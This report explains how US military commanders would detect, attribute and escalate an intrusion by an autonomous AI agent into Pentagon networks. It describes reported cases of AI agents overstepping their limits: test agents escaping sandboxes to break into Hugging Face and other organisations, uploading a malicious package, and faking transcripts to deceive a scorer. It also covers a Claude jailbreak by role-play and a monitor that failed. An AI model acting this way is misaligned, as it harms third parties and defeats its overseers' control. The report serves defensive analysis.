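# Who decides when an autonomous AI breaks into US military networks: command, presidential approval and escalation

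## The threat, the networks and the people in command

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions on computers without a person directing each one. The model receives a goal, issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, repeating this until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. Companies mostly use agents to write and test software, but agents also broke into networks repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Hackers were using some of them, and others had strayed outside their developers' tests. If defenders found an agent inside US military networks, technicians at a headquarters in Maryland would respond first, and the response might end with a decision that only the President can make.

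In an AI-driven intrusion, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a network and chooses most of the steps itself, though people may have picked the target. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with very little human input, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*.

Agents find and exploit flaws faster than people do, so minor flaws now matter more. Network defenders used to repair the critical ones and leave the minor ones for later. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in September 2026 that an agent can combine several minor flaws to break in. According to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), he also said that there were ten times as many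 zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) as before, and admitted that the military had put off maintaining its systems for three decades. This delay has left a backlog of small, old flaws that an agent can use.

A state can train only so many good hackers, but an agent is software, and anyone with enough computing power can run hundreds of copies at once. Locking out one copy leaves the others running. A human intruder has a purpose and usually an employer, so a government has someone to threaten, bargain with or arrest. An agent that has strayed from its task may be acting on nobody's orders, which leaves the government with no obvious person to threaten.

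Stanton plays down this last difference. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that he thinks the defences against an AI intruder are the same whether or not anyone meant it to attack. He is probably right about keeping intruders out, since a locked account stops a spy's agent and a stray one alike. The difference matters after entry, when someone has to work out whom to call, whom to warn, and whether the agent has an owner who can switch it off.

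### Four cases

An AI agent working under a foreign state's direction is the closest case to ordinary espionage. The state chose the target and can call the agent off, so there is a government to warn or retaliate against. Besides the Claude campaign of 2025, Just Security cites an attack that Taiwan announced in 2026 and suspects China-linked groups of carrying out. The Israeli company Dream concluded that agents carried out that attack from the first reconnaissance to the removal of data. Foreign users ran the Claude campaign with an American model, so identifying the model is not enough to identify the attacker.

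An agent from an AI company or a contractor can also stray into a network that nobody sent it to attack. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Claude models entered three outside organisations this way during security tests. OpenAI's agents did the same to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner of such an agent is subject to American law, wants it stopped, and can normally cut off its computing power. A contractor's agent may not need to break in, because an employee can give it a password.

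If the military's own AI agent acted outside its orders, it would already be inside the network. Cyber Command, the US military command responsible for defending military networks and for operations in cyberspace, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. Its budget documents describe responding to threats faster than human operators alone can, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon also signed agreements to bring commercial models onto classified networks, with companies including OpenAI and Google. The broadcaster DW reported that seven companies signed, while Just Security reported eight.

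The harm such a model can do depends on which systems it can access. One interviewee in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude, the first commercial model approved by the Pentagon for classified use, as confined to a few closely controlled places, with no connection to weapons. An agent that defends networks needs wider powers because its job includes changing settings. In the September speech, Stanton gave the example of an agent that changes a configuration and cuts the radio link of an infantryman under fire. He said he would not let anyone release an agent on his network without knowing what it was doing. Just Security warns that an American agent on an offensive mission could slip out of control, damage the wrong systems and draw the United States into a confrontation with the state it has hit.

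An uncontrolled agent is one that no person or state is directing or can reliably stop. The test agents that strayed don't meet this definition because, although nobody told them to attack their victims, their developers could still end the test.

Researchers and legislators usually call this threat "loss of control", but they define the term differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, collected the definitions. The think tank RAND uses the term when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In a 2025 statement, scientists meeting in Shanghai limited it to systems that operate "outside of anyone's control". A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes an AI that deviates from its operators' rules or works beyond its intended scope.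 A company's stray agent or a disobedient military one would already qualify under the bill. The narrower meaning is more useful for deciding who has to act, because it depends on whether anyone can still switch the agent off.

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. An uncontrolled agent in a military network would most plausibly be a bounded event, though it would be a deviation if defenders shut it out within the hour.

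One case can turn into another. A state's agent may escape its operators' control, and a company's stray agent becomes an uncontrolled one once copies of it run on machines the company cannot find. Officials will probably not know on the first day which case they are dealing with.

### The networks

The Pentagon calls its networks, taken together, the Department of War Information Network. Older documents still use "Department of Defense Information Network", as does the website of DoD Cyber Defense Command, which defends it. *Statement for the Record* (Stanton, 2026), presented to a Senate subcommittee in March, describes many networks that share a common backbone for moving data around the world. Military traffic meets the public internet at a limited number of access points, where defenders inspect and block traffic.

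Inside that boundary, the military separates its networks by level of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified information and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Coalition networks link American forces with allies. Ships, aircraft, missile batteries and early-warning sensors have their own computers, many of which exchange data with the larger networks. According to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), the annual account that the head of Cyber Command gives to the Senate, state-sponsored hackers probe both the weapons systems and the information network.

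The law divides the same equipment differently. A national security system is a government computer system used for military, intelligence or classified work, and it has its own security rules. The definition in title 44 of the US Code covers systems used for intelligence, codes and ciphers, commanding forces or weapons, along with any system that holds classified information. It excludes systems for routine business such as payroll. The current presidential policy, the White House's 2026 memorandum *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, also includes Pentagon systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the department's mission. An unclassified system can therefore be a national security system, and an intruder on NIPRNet may already be inside one.

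Physical and technical barriers separate the classified networks from the internet, but data has to cross them as intelligence moves down to units in the field and reports move up. It passes through "cross-domain solutions", devices that check data moving between levels of secrecy. The White House memorandum provides for common requirements and testing for these devices, and also allows software to keep two levels apart on a single system. Stanton described a related arrangement to the audience in Harper's report. A corps commander may accept risky data inside his own area, but anything that leaves it for the wider SIPRNet must pass a security appliance. The protection depends on the appliance and the people who configure it, and Stanton added that training those people is far from trivial.

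Software can also give an intruder a way into isolated classified networks. Contractors test some tools on NIPRNet and later install them on those networks, so a backdoor planted in the code during testing could be installed with the tool. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an investigation by the magazine WIRED, describes this as a risk that experts raised, and no evidence shows that it has happened. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, says in the article that the government's code scanners look for mistakes and may miss a backdoor that someone built on purpose. He also says that unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, such as the location of a dangerous material and the weak points of the building that stores it, even if each is harmless alone.

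The Pentagon is replacing its separate networks with a common design. Stanton's Senate statement describes a single network fabric at the Secret level, which will replace many single-purpose networks, and a coalition network due to start work by January 2027. A common design makes networks easier to monitor and repair, but a flaw in one place is likely to exist everywhere. The intended remedy is "zero trust", a design that continually checks every user and device so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot move freely to the next. The military's deadline for reaching its target level of zero trust is the end of fiscal 2027, so the protection is still incomplete.

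As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that an uncontrolled agent has broken into a classified US military network. The nearest reported case concerns NIPRNet. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relays WIRED's finding that a contractor gave a Claude agent his or her login, that the agent worked on the network for two months, and that it appears to have sent passwords and a network map to a risky outside website. Accenture, the contractor's firm, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. Even in WIRED's account, a person had let the agent in and given it work.

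*Claude Mythos Reportedly Broke Into Nearly All US Classified Systems*, a headline from the Slovak news outlet Denník Štandard, goes much further. Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and Just Security cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was deploying it for offensive operations with Anthropic's support. The headline fits an authorised test at least as well as an escape. Such a test would still expose weaknesses in the networks, but the agent would have been acting under orders. The lack of public evidence is less reassuring than usual, because the Pentagon told WIRED that it does not comment on the state of its networks.

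### The chain of command and the offices beside it

Under Title 10 of the US Code, military orders pass from the President to the Secretary of War and then to the combatant commanders, unless the President directs otherwise. Combatant commanders are senior officers who each direct operations in a region of the world or a field such as space. The department has been called the Department of War since 2025, but its name in statute is still "Department of Defense". Pete Hegseth was still Secretary on 1 December 2026, when Myers (2026), in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, asked his office about the results of his order to reduce the number of generals.

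Cyber Command has been a combatant command since 2018. General Joshua Rudd took charge of it on 20 March 2026, according to his official NSA biography, *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. His posture statement describes three kinds of force. The Cyber National Mission Force goes after foreign hackers who threaten the country, and four headquarters led by the armed services support the other combatant commands. The Cyber Defense Command runs and protects the military's own networks.

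Stanton commands the last of these, the network-defence headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. Hegseth raised its standing in May 2025 by making it a "subordinate unified command" under Cyber Command (Mavica, 2026, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). It leads the response to attacks on the networks, so its commander would hear of a suspected AI intruder before anyone in Washington did. Stanton also directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which builds and operates much of the equipment. Because he holds both posts, he avoids a negotiation between the people who run a network and the people who want to cut part of it off. He still has to take account of the other combatant commands, whose operational plans all depend on sending orders and data over these networks.

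The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's highest-ranking military officer but is outside the chain of command. By law the Chairman is the principal military adviser to the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary, and commands no forces. The President may send orders through the Chairman, who relays them but does not make the decisions. General Dan Caine took the post in April 2025.

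The National Manager oversees the security of national security systems across the government. The Director of the National Security Agency holds this role, so it belongs to General Rudd, who also leads Cyber Command. Under the White House memorandum, he may issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to act at once on one of its systems in response to a known or suspected threat. These directives can apply to civilian departments, which military commanders cannot command, and to systems that contractors run for an agency. A separate clause preserves existing authorities, so the directive adds to the chain of command without replacing it. Rudd told the Senate that holding both jobs lets him decide "at the speed of war". But if he misreads an intrusion, he could repeat the mistake in both his Cyber Command orders and his emergency directives.

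The Committee on National Security Systems usually sets standards, but it can also order protective action. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the National Manager.

Decisions beyond any one department's authority go to the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council, which prepares recommendations for the President. The Secretary of War attends, and the Chairman attends as an adviser. The committee cannot give orders to commanders, so even if its members agree that Cyber Command should act, the order has to come from the President or the Secretary. These roles are public, but the standing orders that set how far each officer may go without asking are mostly classified.

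The White House also has a national cyber director, who advises the President on cyber policy and has no place in the chain of command. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Sean Cairncross lost that job in November 2026 after widespread technology outages, and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is filling in. The chief information officer also represents the Secretary of War on the Committee on National Security Systems. If Davies keeps her Pentagon duties while she fills in, she will hold the department's seat on that committee and also run the White House office that may recommend an adviser to it.

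## Establishing that an AI is behind the intrusion, and whose it is

Before these officers can choose a response, they need to know what is in the network. The first alarm usually shows something small, such as a login at an odd hour or a machine scanning its neighbours. Investigators then have to work out whether an AI is choosing the intrusion's steps and whether anyone controls it. The answers inform attribution, the judgment of who or what caused an intrusion and with what intent. In a RAND crisis exercise, players chose differently depending on whom they blamed.

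Investigators may be sure that the intruder is an AI agent and still not know who started it. "Control" also covers several separate facts: who launched the agent, who set its task, whose computers run the model and who can shut it off. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI filled all four roles, but it took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible.

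### Signs that an AI is choosing the steps

Speed is the most obvious sign. An agent can read the result of one command and issue the next within seconds, and it works through the night. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the victim's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or one every 11 seconds averaged over 24 hours. The day before had 1,135, or one every 76 seconds, which a few people working in shifts could match.

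An ordinary script can also run thousands of commands a minute, but it only repeats what its author wrote. Quick adaptation is better evidence of an agent. For example, a command fails, and seconds later the intruder tries something different that accounts for the error. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The security company Sysdig judged that an agent led it once the attacker was inside. The intruder took two cloud credentials, used them through 11 internet addresses and copied a database, all in under an hour. A skilled person with prepared tools might manage that too, and an attacker who wants to hide an agent can tell it to work slowly.

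Agents also work in parallel. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described commands coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. When one agent posted a working method, hundreds of others took it up. But a large human team or a network of hijacked computers can also act in parallel. Investigators can also recognise an AI and still misjudge how many agents are involved. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's engineers wrote of "the agent", in the singular.

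An intruder's techniques reveal little about whether it is an AI. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the attackers' path through Hugging Face familiar and says its existing detection rules already cover each stage. The military's sensors would therefore have a fair chance of catching an agent, but the alert would look much like one for a human hacker.

Text and code can be more revealing. OpenAI's agents gave themselves names such as PHASEONE10841 and wrote notes to one another in folder names, starting each with "zz" so it would appear at the top of the list. A defender who found folders like these would have good reason to suspect a group of agents. Model-written code is much weaker evidence, because programmers and hackers now routinely use models to write code. It shows that a model wrote the program, perhaps weeks earlier, but not who ran it. An attacker can also imitate a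 model's style or edit it out.

Investigators also need AI to read this material. Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own machines before an incident. On a classified network that is close to a requirement, since investigators can't send the evidence to an outside company.

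Defenders can also look for calls to a model provider. If a company hosts the model, the agent must contact that company's servers at every step, and an agent running inside a military network would do so through access points the military monitors. But the Hugging Face attackers' models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the victim saw only the commands they sent. An attacker with an open-weight model needs no provider. Calls to a provider are also normal on networks where staff use AI assistants.

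### Tracing the agent to an owner

A provider's logs are the best evidence available. They can show the task, the account that set it, the model's written reasoning and each action it took. Anthropic discovered the 2025 Claude espionage campaign this way, after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September while monitoring the use of agents in real attacks, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. The attackers had tricked Claude with extended role-playing, so logs like these contain the attackers' cover story as well as their commands, and the account name may also be false.

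Agents can also tamper with the record. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case and found faked entries in about 7 per cent. The agents had broken out of their sandboxes and replaced part of the system that carries out commands, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, never people. METR could not rule out subtler fakes. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Investigators at Fort Meade would need to compare a provider's logs with their own before relying on either.

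Stolen credentials can connect two investigations, because a password or access key is unique. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Planting all three pieces of evidence in two companies' records to frame OpenAI would have been much harder than planting a key.

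Identifying an intruder from a single credential is risky because the credential may belong to someone else. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents, so anyone reading the access records would first have seen the names of ordinary users.

Internet addresses mislead in the same way. The agents launched much of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. In one sequence, they had a public screenshot service load a page containing their code, then read the stolen data from the screenshot. Investigators who follow such a trail reach other victims before they reach the attacker. Hugging Face got further because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's machine while stopping the intrusion. A military team would first have to determine whether it may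 access such a machine.

### The contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

The case that WIRED reported in October 2026 began when a contractor connected the agent to a Pentagon system. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) relays that this happened earlier in the year. According to WIRED's sources, the contractor wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers. The contractor's login gave the agent administrator rights and let it skip the normal security checks. The system served several intelligence agencies and held sensitive but unclassified information.

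Few of the usual signs would have helped identify the agent. The login was valid, writing code was the contractor's job, and the network allowed internet access, so the records would have looked like those of a busy contractor. That may be why the agent ran for two months before anyone discovered it, though 凤凰网 does not say who did. WIRED's sources say that Accenture's staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Constantin quotes one of the sources calling it "100 percent a national security threat". Accenture rejects the allegations but has not said who carried out the investigation it relies on, so it remains disputed whether the first, less alarming explanation was wrong.

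The contractor launched the agent, but someone else may have been able to steer it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had marked the outside website as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers slip instructions to coding agents and steal credentials. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. The passwords may still be on that site, and a thief who used them later would look just like the contractor. The Pentagon had barred its staff from using Claude by the time of WIRED's report, so traffic from NIPRNet to Anthropic's servers should now stand out.

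### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Around 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They cut off that access, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders had not understood why the message board mattered.

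The next day agents began using another unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, from a combination of several signals. It uses a language model to sort security alerts. It shut the intrusion down on 13 July and three days later correctly announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion, but it did not know which model was involved. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had broken or an unrestricted open-weight one.

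OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its announcement, as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's alarm went off again over activity inside its own network, but it saw no connection to Hugging Face until the credentials matched the next day. OpenAI worked out that the intrusion was its own 23 days after the June alert, and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents misbehaving.

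The explanation of the motive changed as well. Hugging Face thought that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and many commentators repeated this. In late August METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would disqualify them for how they got them, so they looked for clues about how to deceive it. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Correcting the account of the motive took six weeks, even with the company's cooperation and over a thousand transcripts.

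### Claude models in outside organisations

Nobody noticed the Claude break-ins at the time, and Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

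In every test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, where the model stole credentials and used them to get further in. Although PyPI had removed the package, the model's owner did not learn of the attack until the July review.

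The first search also missed an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. These four incidents do not include one that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions separately, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

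In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the PyPI attack, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the attack to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured finishing the task.

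Investigators should treat an agent's written reasoning as cautiously as they would a suspect's statement. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring programs, which reads such reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

### From the agent's owner to a government's intent

Technical attribution can establish which model acted, from which computers and on whose account. It is a political judgment whether a government intended the intrusion, and the same logs can support either answer. Schneier says the Hugging Face intrusion would have been an international crisis if the agents had done the same things but the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

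An AI agent's behaviour is weak evidence of intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but explored what it could do and was fairly cautious. An agent sent to spy would be just as careful, because breaking things attracts attention.

To show that no one ordered an attack, the AI's owner has to prove a negative. OpenAI came about as close to doing so as anyone could. It let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They could read the agents' instructions, which told the agents to use only one specified flaw in the assigned target. But OpenAI set the dates under review, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the removals took out nothing important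 to its conclusions except where the report notes it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* accepted early on that there was no outside adversary, but advised reading OpenAI's account sceptically because a story about a dangerously capable model is also good marketing.

A foreign intelligence service is very unlikely to give American investigators that kind of access. It could hand over a set of harmless instructions written after the fact. It could also have given the agent a vague goal and few limits, without ever ordering an attack on a particular network. Since July 2026, any government can point to a real case in which agents attacked someone without orders. A guilty government could easily claim that the same thing had happened to it, and an innocent one would make the claim in the same words. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July adds the difficulty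 that an owner can deny involvement in good faith and be wrong. A denial on the first day should therefore change the assessment very little.

If a company halts a model and the intrusion stops within minutes, investigators have good evidence of whose agent it was and that someone could still stop it. The test is less useful for establishing intent, and the timing could be a coincidence. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped together early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

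The Pentagon has misjudged the intent of human intruders before. In February 1998 somebody broke into unclassified military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, in a case investigators named Solar Sunrise. The United States was sending forces to the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, and some of the intruders' traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, so officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. Within weeks, investigators had traced the attack to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been coaching them.

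The technical evidence in 1998 was sound, since the traffic had passed through the Gulf. Officials wrongly suspected Iraq because they read a motive into the timing and assumed that only a state could cause so much trouble. They had weeks to discover their mistake. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single compromised process to administrator-level control across several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so a President might have to decide how to respond while the leading theory was still as mistaken as the one about Iraq.

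### What an honest briefing would say

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, instructs them to separate the likelihood of an explanation from their confidence in the evidence for it. An official can then tell the President that an explanation for the intrusion is probably true but that the evidence is thin.

Suppose that, six hours after the first alarm, defenders have counted several hundred simultaneous sessions on NIPRNet. All of them use the valid logins of two contractors, adapt within seconds when a command fails, and send data to a rented server abroad. Cyber Command has checked its own agents and found none where they shouldn't be. The percentages below are illustrative, but a briefing should include similar figures.

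| Explanation | Likelihood | Confidence | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state is directing an agent | 40% | Low | Up: the same server appears in earlier espionage by that state. Down: the agent ignores valuable files and pursues some narrow task. |
| A contractor's agent has strayed, or an outsider is steering it | 30% | Low | Up: a contractor admits connecting one. Down: both logins turn up in an old leak of passwords. |
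| An AI company's test agent has escaped | 15% | Low | Up: a company finds matching credentials or server names in its logs. Down: several companies search their logs and find nothing. |
| People are running scripts, with no AI choosing the steps | 10% | Moderate | Up: the quick adaptations turn out to follow a fixed list. Down: the intruder solves a problem that no script could have anticipated. |
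| An agent is running that nobody directs or can stop | 5% | Very low | Up: an owner comes forward, shuts its systems down and the activity continues. Down: the activity stops on command. |

A foreign state is the most likely explanation on the list, at 40 per cent, but the briefer should also say that, more likely than not, no foreign state is directing the attack. Investigators can improve the estimates most quickly by calling the two contractors and the main AI companies. They should give the companies the stolen credentials and server names to search for, because OpenAI recognised its own agents only when it could compare such details with Hugging Face's.

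## Reporting the intrusion up to the President

Under the published rules, the first people to notice a serious intrusion must report it within minutes, but nobody has a deadline for telling the Secretary of War or the President.

Two documents cover most of the reporting route. Inside the military, staff follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (CJCSM 6510.01B, 2012). Beyond the Pentagon, they follow President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016), which sets out who leads and who coordinates when an incident involves several agencies.

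Both are dated but probably still in force. The manual is on the Joint Staff's website, but it was last confirmed as current in December 2014 and still describes Cyber Command as part of another command. Cyber Command can change the deadlines by order, and its list of events that must be reported to its commander is on a classified website. The actual deadlines may therefore be shorter than the published ones.

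A presidential directive stays in effect under later presidents unless one of them supersedes it, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a guide by EPIC, an American privacy group. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the administration planned to re-examine PPD-41. The strategy came out on 6 March 2026 without its promised action plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*. No replacement for PPD-41 appears to have come out since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, a June 2026 memorandum on national security systems, cancelled two older directives by name, but not PPD-41. A secret revision is still possible, since presidents need not publish their directives.

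| Step | What triggers it | Published deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator alerts the service's cyber component | An intrusion with high impact | 15 minutes for the alert, 4 hours for a report |
| Service component alerts Cyber Command | The same | 15 minutes after it learns of the intrusion; database entry within 6 hours of discovery |
| Agency informs the National Manager or a chief information officer | An incident above the thresholds that NSPM-12 called for | None published |
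| Cyber Command informs the Secretary's office | "As required" | None |
| Pentagon informs other agencies and National Security Council staff | An incident that concerns them | "Rapidly" |
| Council staff take it to the deputies, then the Principals Committee | A need for higher-level guidance | None |
| Principals Committee takes it to the President | A decision beyond any department's authority | None |

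### From the network operator to Cyber Command

The manual sorts events into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. Category 1 covers intrusions with an administrator's powers, and Category 2 covers those with an ordinary user's. Others cover failed attempts, rule-breaking by authorised users, and suspicious activity that is still under investigation.

An AI agent that breaks into a network belongs in Category 1 or 2, even if nobody meant any harm. It doesn't fit Category 7, malicious software, because that category covers only code that adversaries made or planted, and excludes code that gives someone interactive control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count automated tools with an open communications channel as interactive. A technician can therefore report the intrusion without first determining whose agent it is.

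Suppose the intrusion in the briefing above began at 2 a.m., when a technician at an Air Force base saw one contractor's account working on a dozen machines at once. The machines schedule supply flights, so she rates the impact as high. She has until 2:15 to alert the Air Force's cyber component, which then has 15 minutes to alert Cyber Command. A written report is due at 6 a.m. and an entry in the military's shared incident database at 8 a.m. The briefing starts six hours after the first alarm, when some bases might still be filing their entries.

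If she can't tell what she is looking at, she can file it under Category 8, "Investigating". Her first report is then due by the deadline for the most severe possible interpretation of what she has seen. This is a sensible rule for intrusions by AI agents, because the early signs are ambiguous.

Commanders report intrusions separately from technicians. When an intruder gets into one of the systems most important to military missions, the unit's commander must send senior leaders a message called an OPREP-3 as soon as possible. Under the manual, the commander may not delay the first message to gather more detail. Some reports also go to the National Military Command Center, the Joint Staff's round-the-clock operations room, so senior officers in the Pentagon may hear of the intrusion before the technical report is finished.

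### From Cyber Command to the Secretary

Cyber Command contributes most at this stage by combining reports from different bases. A base that sees a contractor's account behaving oddly may reasonably think the case minor, even if thirty others are seeing the same thing. Only a headquarters that receives all the reports can see that several hundred sessions are coordinated.

Under the manual, Cyber Command sends summaries and reports of significant incidents to the Secretary's office through the Joint Staff "as required", with no time limit. The Secretary still needs to hear early, because Obama (2016), in *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, made him responsible for managing the response on the military's networks, with other agencies in support. In most other serious incidents, the FBI leads the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security leads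 the technical help to victims.

General Rudd is both the National Manager and the commander of Cyber Command, so he should hear of the intrusion in both roles at the same time. As National Manager, he recommends how to respond to incidents that affect national security systems across the government. But his two staffs receive different reports. A civilian department with a classified network does not report through the military's tiers, so Rudd depends on that department to recognise the incident and report it.

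### From the Pentagon to the President

Under PPD-41, the first agency to become aware of a cyber incident must "rapidly notify" the other relevant agencies. The formal White House process applies to "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's security, foreign relations, economy or public. The Cyber Response Group coordinates policy for these incidents. Its members are senior people from the departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. If the group needs higher-level guidance, it makes recommendations to the Deputies Committee, which consists of the departments' second-ranking officials and works below the Principals Committee.

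The Cyber Response Group, either committee, or any two participating agencies can also set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to manage the response day to day. Such a group would be useful if the agent had spread from NIPRNet to a contractor and a civilian department. It can't command anyone, because each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment.

It is unclear who would chair the Cyber Response Group today. Obama gave the job to the White House cybersecurity coordinator or an "equivalent successor", and later presidents have reorganised the staff. The national cyber director would be an obvious adviser, but that office has only an acting head. Sean Cairncross, the former director, lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

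Rudd can still phone the Secretary, and the Secretary can still phone the President, because PPD-41 leaves existing authority untouched. In a fast intrusion, those calls will probably come before any committee meets, so the President would hear one department's account before the FBI and the intelligence agencies could challenge it. In 1998, officials who wrongly suspected Iraq would have made that call with confidence.

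### Scoring one intrusion

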